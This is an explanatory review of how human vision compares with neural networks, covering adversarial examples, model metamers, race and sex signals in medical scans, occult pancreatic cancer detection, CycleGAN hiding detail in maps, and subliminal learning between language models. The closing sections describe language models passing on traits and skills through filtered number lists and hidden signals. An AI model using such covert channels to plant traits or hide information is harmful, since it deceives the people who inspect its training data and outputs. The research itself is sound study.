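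Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which apply small filters across a picture, with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it directly. When people chose between two copies of a photograph altered towards the same category, they preferred the one made with self-attention networks. Those perturbations followed the photograph's edges more closely, and people tended to prefer the copy whose perturbation had stronger edges. This supports the conclusion that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical regularities of natural images, but the signal they share may partly be ordinary contour information at very low contrast.

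The attacks favoured patterns that people and networks might share, because each perturbation had to fool six networks together and keep working when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted. Perturbations that relied on faults peculiar to one network, like those Nakkiran exploited, would rarely have met these requirements. The results therefore probably overstate how much people respond to an ordinary attack on a single network.

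### Changes that robust networks find

Perturbations made with robust networks influence people much more than those made with standard networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs using either a standard ResNet-50 or robust versions of it. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed.

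The budget limited the total change to 30, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which ranged from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the whole picture, this would move each value by about 20 steps out of 255. This is larger than the changes Veerabadran and colleagues used with unlimited viewing, and the attack could concentrate it in one place. But two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure, and people can still recognise what a picture shows after random noise of size 30 is added.

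Perturbations from the standard network had little effect on people. With perturbations from a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When these perturbations were designed to produce a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

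Human vision therefore has weak points too, where a fairly small, well-chosen change alters what people see. A second robust network of the same design was still about twice as sensitive to such changes as people. The contrast between the two kinds of perturbation fits the division into robust and non-robust features, since an attack on a robust network has to change features that also matter to people.

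Robust networks match people's responses only partly. Reznik and colleagues tested robust networks on generated pictures that were not slightly altered photographs. Pairs of the 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as such networks agreed with people. Networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more often. Adversarial training specifies how a network should behave near natural photographs, but it does not directly specify where the boundary between "frog" and "lion" should lie elsewhere.

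Greater accuracy does not reliably bring networks closer to people either. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks and compared the perturbations with maps of the parts of each picture that people use to recognise the object, such as an animal's face. More accurate networks needed larger perturbations to change their answers (a correlation of 0.70), but the perturbations matched the human maps less well (−0.53). Networks trained to rely on the same parts as people did better on both measures. Linsley and colleagues did not test whether the attacked pictures misled people, so their result concerns only where the networks are sensitive.

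*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to find images that people disagree about, by generating images near the point where a network switches from one category to another, such as from frog to turtle. People took longer to respond to the images that divided them more. Further training on people's choices improved a network's predictions by about 4% for the group and about 2% for individuals. Responses to a pattern may therefore vary from one viewer to another, and a bias averaged across viewers hides that variation.

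### Pictures that only a network recognises

Adversarial examples are pictures that look the same to people but that a network treats as different. The reverse test uses pictures that a network treats as the same but that look different to people. The idea comes from colour vision, where physically different lights that look identical are called metamers. A system's metamers show which differences it discards. *MAME* (2025) recounts, for example, that the discovery of metameric lights showed that people do not sense wavelength directly.

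Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activity. All later stages respond almost identically to the two pictures because their input is almost identical. They also required the network to give both pictures the same label.

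If a network discarded only what people ignore when they recognise an object, people should still recognise the adjusted picture. About 20 people in each experiment sorted these adjusted pictures, called metamers, into 16 categories. They recognised most metamers from early stages, which closely resemble the original photograph. For the last stages of standard networks, their accuracy fell almost to chance, and many of the pictures looked like noise. Similarly, late-stage metamers from networks trained to recognise spoken words mostly sounded like noise to listeners, although the networks still recognised the words.

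A late-stage metamer shows a limit of the network. By that stage, the network has discarded most of what distinguishes a photograph of a cat from something close to static, a difference obvious to any person. The experiment shows that the network's final answer does not depend on the discarded information, even though that information was present in the input and often survived the early stages.

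Networks trained without labels also produced unrecognisable metamers, so these failures are not specific to learning from labels. Training networks to rely less on texture did not make their metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training did, though the metamers were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. Adding random noise of the same strength during training did not have this benefit. Among adversarially trained networks, the ones that best resisted attacks did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers, so resistance to changes that people ignore does not ensure that a network responds to the changes they notice.

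Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers. The metamers people recognised best were also the ones other networks recognised best. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this with a wider range of networks, including a vision transformer (an image network that uses self-attention). Late-stage metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but those made to match several networks at once were easier to recognise.

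Such pictures can still carry information that a new network can learn to use. Ilyas and colleagues used nearly the same procedure to rebuild training images from a standard network's features, and a new network trained on the results classified 87.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The two experiments are not directly comparable because they used different image sets and starting points. Still, a metamer that another network fails to recognise may contain useful information about the category. The failure shows only that this network is not already using that information in the same way.

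Large visible changes can have a similar effect without matching a network's internal activity. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) altered pictures as much as possible while keeping a network's answer correct. On CIFAR-10, the network stayed 100% accurate and almost completely confident when the pictures were mostly coloured noise. A separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of them. Random noise of the same size reduced that second network's accuracy further, to about 15%, so the altered pictures had kept some evidence that other systems could use. Only five people took part in the direct human test, so most of the numbers come from a network used in place of a human viewer.

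### Patterns that people do not register or barely use

A person can fail to use a pattern because it never gets past the eye, or because it has almost no influence on the decision. Differences between lights that produce identical responses in the cones never get past the eye, and neither does detail too fine for it to resolve. People would score at chance on any forced-choice question about such differences, however many people answered. The small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured shows that at least part of their perturbations got past the eye. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which early visual areas responded differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise.

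Tests that ask people to spot the change can miss this kind of sensitivity. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) showed 26 people pairs of faces and asked which one had been altered, with "both images are the same" as a third option. They were right 60.8% of the time at a budget of 8 steps out of 255 and 35% of the time at 4 steps, where guessing would give about 33%. The study concludes that people cannot distinguish the pictures at 4 steps, but the third option let them report no difference whenever they felt unsure. The 780 judgements at each budget were also too few to detect a bias of two points like the one Veerabadran and colleagues found at a budget of 2.

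Studies of newer models that answer questions about images face the same difficulty. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) asked people to sort a mixture of altered and clean pictures. Participants identified 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. These percentages alone do not measure sensitivity, because someone who rarely calls any picture altered will also miss most of the altered ones. Measuring sensitivity also requires knowing how often people called clean pictures altered.

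A companion test in the same study compared four attacks that could change each pixel by at most 16 steps. Ten people saw 40 altered pictures, were told that exactly half were altered, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They chose 84% of the pictures from one attack but only about 30% of those from each of the two least visible attacks, so the maximum change per pixel is a poor guide to what people notice. Attacks on current models also work with smaller changes. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) studies changes of at most 4 steps per pixel that make Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, describe a different picture. The forced-choice evidence that such attacks influence people still comes mainly from attacks on older image classifiers.

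A single perturbation probably contains both kinds of pattern. Its finest detail may be lost in the eye, while faint changes along an edge reach the brain and slightly affect the choice. An average bias of a few points does not show which part caused it. To find out, an experimenter would have to remove one part at a time and see whether the bias disappears.

The distinction matters because a weak signal can be strengthened, but neither practice nor pooling more people's answers can recover a difference that the eye discards completely. If people were right 52% of the time on every pair of pictures and their errors were independent, a majority vote of about 1,700 people would be right 95% of the time. Higher contrast or practice might also help one person use the signal.

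## Information in medical images that clinicians do not see

The experiments with adversarial examples used pictures altered to fool a network. Researchers can run a test on unaltered medical images because the correct answer can come from a patient's records rather than from anyone's reading of the image. Those records might include the race a patient stated on a form, the sex listed in a registry, or a cancer found by biopsy a year after the scan. Researchers can train a network to predict such a fact from the scan, then compare the network's and specialists' answers with the record.

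This works only if the label does not depend on anyone's reading of the image. Many disease labels in medical datasets come from radiologists' reports, so a network trained on them is learning from human readers.

When labels come from patient records, the hospital that recorded them usually took the images too, and it may have used different machines or procedures for different patients. A network can then predict the label from traces that the machine or procedure left in the image. Researchers call this a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the task and so fails in others.

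### Race in X-rays and CT scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). They used three collections of more than 220,000 chest X-rays each and smaller sets of other scans. They define race as a social, political and legal category, so the networks must be detecting something that correlates with it.

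The table gives their results as AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Basis of the prediction | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the collection used in training | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different collection | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT from a different collection, whole study | 0.87 to 0.90 |
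| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

Build, breast density and disease differ on average between racial groups, but none of them predicts race nearly as well as the networks do from the images. The networks still predicted race accurately when Gichoya and colleagues compared only patients of similar body-mass index (AUC 0.92 to 0.99) or only patients with no disease on the X-ray (AUC 0.91 to 0.95).

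These comparisons are less conclusive than they look. Body-mass index is a single number, while an X-ray shows the shape of the whole chest, so the index could predict poorly even if the network relied on body build. One result also suggests that disease contributed to the network's predictions, since the AUC fell to 0.75 when the training data had the same mix of diseases in each group. But balancing the diseases probably meant discarding many images, which would lower the AUC by itself, so it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from disease.

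Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on high-pass filtered X-rays, which contain only fine detail. The networks still predicted race well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. With a low-pass filter, the networks performed well until the picture was heavily degraded. Images of 160 by 160 pixels were enough for an AUC above 0.95, and even 4 by 4 pixels gave better results than chance. One ninth of the picture usually gave almost as good results as the whole picture. The information seems to be spread through the whole image and across coarse and fine detail, and the team could not identify what it consists of.

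The evidence about people is weaker here than the evidence about networks. Gichoya and colleagues describe a widely held but tacit belief among radiologists that nobody can tell a patient's race from a scan. This belief is weaker evidence than a forced-choice test would be, because such tests have found small sensitivities that people did not know they had.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

Ophthalmologists have examined the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s without noticing a reliable difference between men and women. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network trained on about 1.78 million images predicted sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.97.

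In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) repeated the task with an automated tool that clinicians can use without programming. They trained it on 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study, and it reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. In one test photograph, the recorded sex differed from the person's genetic sex, and the model's prediction matched the genetic sex. A single case is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a model can correctly classify an image that was mislabeled.

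Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which were taken with a different camera model and included many patients with eye disease. Most of the fall seems to come from the disease. Accuracy was 69.4% in eyes with damage at the fovea, where vision is sharpest. In the other 144 eyes it was 85.4%, close to the original figure, although with so few images chance could easily shift the result by several points. If the model had depended mainly on the first camera, it should have done worse on these eyes too.

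A network might also infer sex from signs of disease, if the disease affects men and women differently. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) chose 2,967 images of eyes damaged by diabetes so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, severity of eye disease and long-term blood sugar. Two networks predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75, so differences in these four factors cannot explain all of the signal. These AUCs are probably lower than Poplin's 0.97 because Delavari and colleagues had only 2,071 training images. They also cite an earlier test in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling sex from such photographs.

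Part of the signal that distinguishes women's retinas from men's can be described. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) report in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* that a simple statistical model using only named measurements predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.78 on 112 eyes of young adults. The measurements include the angles at which blood vessels leave the optic disc (the spot where the nerve leaves the eye), the shape of the disc and the average colour of small areas around it. Women's retinas tended to be slightly greener and bluer, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea.

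The gap between an AUC of 0.78 and one of 0.97 is larger than it looks. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, these AUCs correspond to d′ values of about 1.1 and 2.7. The squared ratio of those values, used earlier to measure human efficiency, is about 17%. This is only a rough guide to how much of the signal people can describe, because the two studies photographed different people and a model fitted to about 110 eyes cannot make the best use of 54 measurements. People also cannot make every named measurement by eye. Few could judge the average green value of a patch of retina, for example, although anyone can see a vessel's angle.

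Yamashita and colleagues also photographed the same 109 schoolchildren every year with one type of camera. The AUC for predicting sex from the named measurements was 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. At 11.5, only five measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and these still overlapped between the groups. Including the weaker measurements improved the prediction, as the many weak features did in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task. The sample is small, but a sex difference that appears around puberty in the same children is hard to attribute to equipment.

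Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, started with a network they had trained to 82.9% accuracy and worked back to the vessel angles. They covered small parts of each photograph with grey squares and observed how the network's answer changed. Covering the area around the optic disc changed it most, and inspecting that area led them to the vessels.

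Dieck and colleagues also tested whether their network detects a patchwork pattern in the retina, which women might have because each of their cells uses only one of its two X chromosomes. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and could not have this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 such eyes as female, so it does not rely on the patchwork. Ophthalmologists had also suggested, half-jokingly, that networks were detecting traces of mascara. Mascara cannot explain vessel angles, but Dieck and colleagues conclude that their network also uses features that nobody has identified, and these might turn out to be artifacts such as makeup.

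### When the picture records the procedure

In 2024 Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. They chose these targets because no X-ray should reveal them. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, published by Dartmouth Health, where several of the team work, describes the accuracy as surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls it moderate. At either level of accuracy, the networks had detected something in the images that correlates with diet.

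The prediction need not have relied on anything about knees. A clinic may use a particular machine and also serve patients who eat more beans, so a network that recognises the machine can predict bean consumption. Dartmouth Health lists X-ray equipment and clinic markers among the likely cues, and says the networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers blocked one cue, the network learned another that it had previously ignored. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* points out that the study also produced maps of the regions that supposedly mattered for diet. A plausible-looking map therefore does not prove that a network uses anatomy. This is a reason for caution about the maps of Delavari and colleagues, which highlight different parts of the retina in men and women.

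Some shortcuts are visible to clinicians. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) gives the example of networks that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain doctors use to treat it. Such a network would do well on a test set full of treated patients but could miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. The paper also mentions a dataset in which knowing which scanner was used was enough to predict hip fractures perfectly.

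The most likely shortcut for predicting race is the way the hospital took the X-ray. The beam in a frontal chest X-ray can pass from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. If one racial group has more front-to-back X-rays, the direction of the beam, called the view, helps to predict race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, credit Lotter's 2024 study of acquisition settings with showing that technical factors such as the view contribute heavily to race prediction. Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, argue that confounders, which are factors associated with both race and the image, mediate the prediction.

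These findings conflict with the claim of Gichoya and colleagues that proxies and imaging-related factors do not explain their results. Their networks remained accurate when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, but this restriction does not control for patient position. Success at a second hospital does not rule out these factors either, because both hospitals may X-ray the same groups at the bedside. The signal is spread across the whole image, which rules out a label in one corner but not a change of exposure, since that would affect every part of the image. Sutariya and Petersen note that networks can predict race from just the number of pixels at each brightness, which could reflect either the patient's tissue or the machine's settings.

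The view is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because patients having a chest CT lie in the scanner in much the same way, and networks still reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on those scans. The evidence therefore supports a mixture of anatomy and procedure, but nobody yet knows the proportions for any of these datasets.

A network that can learn to predict race might not use race when diagnosing disease. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that diagnostic models are very good at predicting race, sex and age without being trained to. Sutariya and Petersen found a weaker signal when they trained a network to diagnose chest disease, froze it, and fitted a small race classifier to its internal features. The classifier's AUC was 0.64, far below that of networks trained directly on race. They also cite Glocker and colleagues, who found about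 as much racial information in single-disease networks as in a network trained only on everyday photographs. This suggests that the diagnostic training added little racial information.

### Controls that separate anatomy from shortcuts

Each common control removes some explanations and leaves others.

| Control | What it can rule out | What may still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Test at another hospital | Cues peculiar to the first hospital | Habits that both hospitals share |
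| Use images from one machine | Differences between machines | Position, exposure and reason for the scan |
| Predict the label from the suspected cause alone | That cause, as the record measures it | A better measure of the same cause in the image |
| Match the groups | Differences in the matched variables | Anything the researchers did not match |
| Crop or cover part of the image | Cues found only in the removed part | Cues spread through the rest |
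| Predict something anatomy cannot reveal | The assumption that high accuracy implies anatomy | Anatomy may still matter for other labels |
| Follow the same people on one camera | Fixed differences between people's equipment | Changes in procedure over the years |

These checks can give different results, as they did for cropping. Sutariya and Petersen cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs before training their diagnostic network. On images from the same hospital, the race AUC did not fall. On images from another hospital, it fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the disease AUC barely changed (0.742 and 0.738). Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the race AUC further, to 0.566, but also lowered the disease AUC to 0.696. Some of the racial information that carries over between hospitals therefore depends on what lies outside the lungs, but the cruder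 method of blacking out that area also removes diagnostic information.

A more direct control changes one thing in the image and leaves the rest alone. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a model that adds signs of a chosen disease to a normal chest X-ray. When the model added signs of one disease, existing diagnostic networks also raised their estimates for others, which suggests that they had learned which diseases tend to occur together. The method requires an edit that adds nothing unintended and a cue that somebody can name, so researchers cannot use it to remove the unidentified part of the race signal.

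The strongest evidence that the models use anatomy comes from results that a shortcut would not produce. Schoolchildren's retinas became easier to tell apart by sex as the children approached puberty, although there was no reason for the camera to affect images of boys and girls differently each year. The named measurements are also evidence, because anyone can check that a vessel angle is a feature of the eye. No comparable measurement has been found for race.

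### Cancer on scans that radiologists had read as normal

Race and sex are already in patients' records, so predicting them from images has no medical use. Detecting a disease that doctors have not yet found is a harder and more valuable test. One of the most direct recent attempts is to detect pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common pancreatic cancer, which doctors often diagnose too late to cure.

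Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*, collected CT scans from 219 patients who were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. Radiologists had originally reported no sign of it. About 40% of the scans dated from 3 to 12 months before the diagnosis, 35% from 12 to 24 months, and the rest from more than 24 months before. The comparison scans came from 1,243 people who had not developed the disease up to three years later, so the labels were based on later outcomes.

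The system, REDMOD, outlines the pancreas automatically, then calculates 40 numbers that describe the tissue inside the outline. Most of them measure texture after a wavelet filter has separated patterns by scale. An ensemble of classifiers combines the numbers into a risk score. Without the filtering, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Because REDMOD analyses only the pancreas, it cannot base its score on a label or a tube elsewhere in the image.

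In a test set of 63 people later diagnosed with cancer and 430 controls, REDMOD detected 73.0% of the cancers and wrongly flagged about 19% of the controls. It detected the cancers a median of 475 days before diagnosis. These rates amount to roughly 46 correct warnings and 81 false ones. About one person in eight in this set went on to have cancer. If only one in a hundred did, the same rates would produce about 26 false alarms for every cancer found.

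Two radiologists who reread the scans without knowing the outcome detected 38.9% of the cancers. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, they detected 23% and REDMOD detected 68%. *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* (GI & Hepatology News) describes the two readers as board-certified abdominal radiologists and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) calls them early-career, though both may be accurate.

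Sensitivity alone does not show who distinguished the scans better, because a reader who flags fewer scans misses more cancers but also raises fewer false alarms. According to GI & Hepatology News, the radiologists had higher specificity in some comparisons, meaning they wrongly flagged fewer healthy people. A reader who caught 38.9% of the cancers while flagging about 4% of the controls would separate the two groups about as well as REDMOD did at its chosen setting. A reader who caught the same share but flagged 15% of the controls would have only half of REDMOD's d′. The size of REDMOD's advantage therefore depends on the radiologists' false-alarm rate.

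Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, told GI & Hepatology News that the relevant information lies "below the threshold of human visual perception". The readers' results suggest that people may perceive some of it. If the readers flagged fewer than 19% of the controls, detecting 38.9% of the cancers is better than guessing. The team calls these cancers visually occult because even experts who look again cannot see a mass, but the scans may contain indirect signs that a reader searching for cancer sometimes notices.

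REDMOD could also be detecting something other than early cancer. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, the team matched patients and controls by age, sex and scan date, yet the patients averaged 69 years old and the controls 64. People who later develop pancreatic cancer may also have diabetes or other conditions that alter the pancreas. REDMOD gave the same result on 90 to 92% of repeat scans, which makes random noise an unlikely explanation, but age and diabetes also persist from one scan to the next. In two further groups, made up only of people without the cancer, it correctly cleared 81.3% of 539 people and 87.5% of 80, which tested for false alarms but not for detection.

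Prospective testing should help, because doctors will choose whom to scan before anyone knows the outcome. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* describes such a trial, AI-PACED, in people with newly diagnosed diabetes and a raised risk of pancreatic cancer. The trial will record false alarms as well as cancers found.

PANDA, another pancreatic system, has far fewer false alarms than REDMOD, but the two do different tasks. PANDA is designed to detect lesions on CT scans taken without contrast dye, while REDMOD is designed to detect changes before any mass is visible. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) reports that PANDA correctly cleared 99.9% of people without the disease in a retrospective evaluation of 20,530 consecutive patients.

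Larger studies of other cancers provide less evidence about human perception. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports 209 previously undiagnosed lung malignancies among nearly 500,000 routine X-rays. A cancer can go undiagnosed because nobody was looking for it, even if it is easy to see. *AI-Guided MRI Cut Delayed Breast Cancer Detection After Normal Mammograms* (Shroff, 2026) describes a tool that scores the risk that a mammogram missed a cancer. An MRI can then supply information that the mammogram never contained, so the benefit to patients does not depend on how much of the cancer was visible there.

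### Unnoticed or non-robust

A pattern that specialists have overlooked may still be robust. The formal definition of robustness concerns worst-case attacks, but the tests on race used blur, noise and filters, and the test on REDMOD used repeat scans.

Some of the retinal signal is almost certainly robust. The angle of a blood vessel is only a weak clue to a patient's sex, but changing each pixel by 4 steps out of 255 cannot move the vessel, so its angle still indicates the same sex after the attack. A standard network that relies on the angle might still give a wrong answer, but the error would come from how the network measures the angle.

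It is less certain that colour signals would survive an attack. If the average green value of a patch differs between men and women by less than 8 steps, an attacker who moves every pixel by 4 steps in the right direction can reverse the difference. The same applies to any part of the race signal that consists of small differences in overall brightness. REDMOD's fine textures may also be vulnerable, since an attack can alter them invisibly.

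Mouton and colleagues found useful non-robust features for diagnosis, but not for race or sex, in chest X-rays and retinal scans. So far, the medical studies show only that specialists had not noticed the race and sex signals. Researchers could estimate how much of each signal is non-robust by training robust networks on the same labels and measuring how far the AUC falls.

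## Signals in machine-made data that readers cannot find

A retinal photograph contains clues to a person's sex whether or not anyone trains a network on it. Networks also produce data, which can carry patterns that people don't notice and nobody intended.

### Detail hidden in a map

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) examined a network F that turns an aerial photograph x into a map and a network G that turns a map into an aerial photograph. They trained the pair on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, without matching any photograph to its own map.

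The training had two goals. Generated pictures had to look real to two further networks, which learned to tell them from genuine ones. A photograph also had to survive the round trip to a map and back, so the loss included the size of the difference

G(F(x)) − x

and a similar term for maps. The designers hoped that F would carry the photograph's content over into the visible parts of the map.

A map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs fit the same map. Yet G restored such details, including black dots on a white roof that the map showed as plain grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's local contrast, fine texture appeared in areas that had looked empty.

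The loss required the map to look real, which ruled out drawing every tree, but also to keep enough information about the trees for the round trip. Faint texture met both requirements, since the loss did not require the information to be visible. Gradient descent therefore adjusted F to add the texture and G to amplify it.

Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of 3 levels out of 256 was enough to do almost the maximum damage to the reconstructed photograph, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varies little from one pixel to the next, did much less harm. Most of the information used to reconstruct the photograph was therefore in the map's fine detail rather than in what people see.

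Chu and colleagues also found that G could produce almost any chosen photograph from almost any map after an invisible change to the map. The required change became smaller as training went on. They compare the training to a continual adversarial attack in which F makes the adversarial examples and G becomes more and more sensitive to them.

The hidden texture can also make generated images less useful as training data. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) used the same kind of network to generate microscope images of cell nuclei for training other networks. Filtering out the finest detail removed the hidden signal, and networks trained on the filtered images were better at outlining real nuclei.

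### Number sequences that pass on a preference

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a language model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In their main experiment, they use a system prompt, which is a standing instruction, to tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might add 654, 823 and 571. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. They then train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. After training, the student names owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

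Other groups have reproduced the effect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised the share of a student model's answers naming wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. The preference depended on context, as the same student named wolves only 12.9% of the time when the system prompt was removed at test time.

The title refers to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The rank limits how complex the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, and concluded that LoRA was responsible for it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) contradicts this. Lower ranks need larger learning rates, and once Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest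 ranks transferred the preference best. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly. The 87% is a best case, because they reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference for each rank.

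Skills can also pass from a teacher model to a student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words and had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. They removed any text about counting letters or spelling. Training on the rest raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher reached 95.2%. In a similar comparison, a student trained on an ordinary model's answers did not improve. With the best system prompt they tried, accuracy was only 29.8%.

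They also tested a skill that the student could not have had before, predicting the outputs of a small network with random weights. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for the best linear formula. But the student learned to do this only when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained on the teacher's text alone learned only the format of the answers.

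### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training a student on the outputs of a teacher with the same starting parameters moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the network has ten outputs for handwritten digits and some extra outputs without a meaning. The teacher trains only on the digits. The student trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it recognises digits much better than chance.

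The mathematics is short if all changes are small. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its skill, and let J list how strongly each extra output responds to each parameter. The teacher's extra outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step of size s towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by s·JᵀJΔ, and the overlap of this step with the teacher's own change is

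Δ · (s JᵀJΔ) = s ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. Its preference for owls is a, and some unrelated output is a + b. Raising a by 1 in the teacher raises the unrelated output by 1. A student with the same starting parameters matches this by raising a and b by 0.5 each, so it gains half of the teacher's added preference for owls. If the student were a different model whose unrelated output was b − a, matching the same increase would lower a by 0.5 and weaken its preference for owls.

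Experiments mostly agree. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron on the letter-counting teacher's answers, its accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% after training on an ordinary model's answers. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that a shared starting model is not strictly necessary for subliminal learning. They used the small language models Pythia and OLMo, including versions of Pythia with different random initial weights or with their training text in a different order. The table gives the share of students that had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

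| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

More than 5% of students would rarely land above every control by chance, so some transfer occurs in every row. Transfer is far weaker between different models, and the medians leave out the students that showed no clear effect. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

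The same-model advantage largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which include the probabilities of animal names even where no animal appears in the text. In one test between Pythia models of different sizes, almost no transfer remained once Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the loss, so most of that signal came from the animal names' probabilities rather than from unrelated data.

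### What in the numbers carries the trait

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, propose that a model's tokens become entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of a number such as "087". The teacher would then write 087 more often, and a student that learned this habit would also become more likely to say "owl". Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect survives without the entangled numbers. They point instead to rare places in a list where teachers with different traits would choose different next numbers.

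Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the instruction to love an animal mostly adds one fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the teacher model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher, its numbers no longer passed on the preference. Removing the corresponding direction from the student eliminated more than half of the acquired behaviour. Different models represent concepts with different directions, which would explain why the numbers have little effect on other models.

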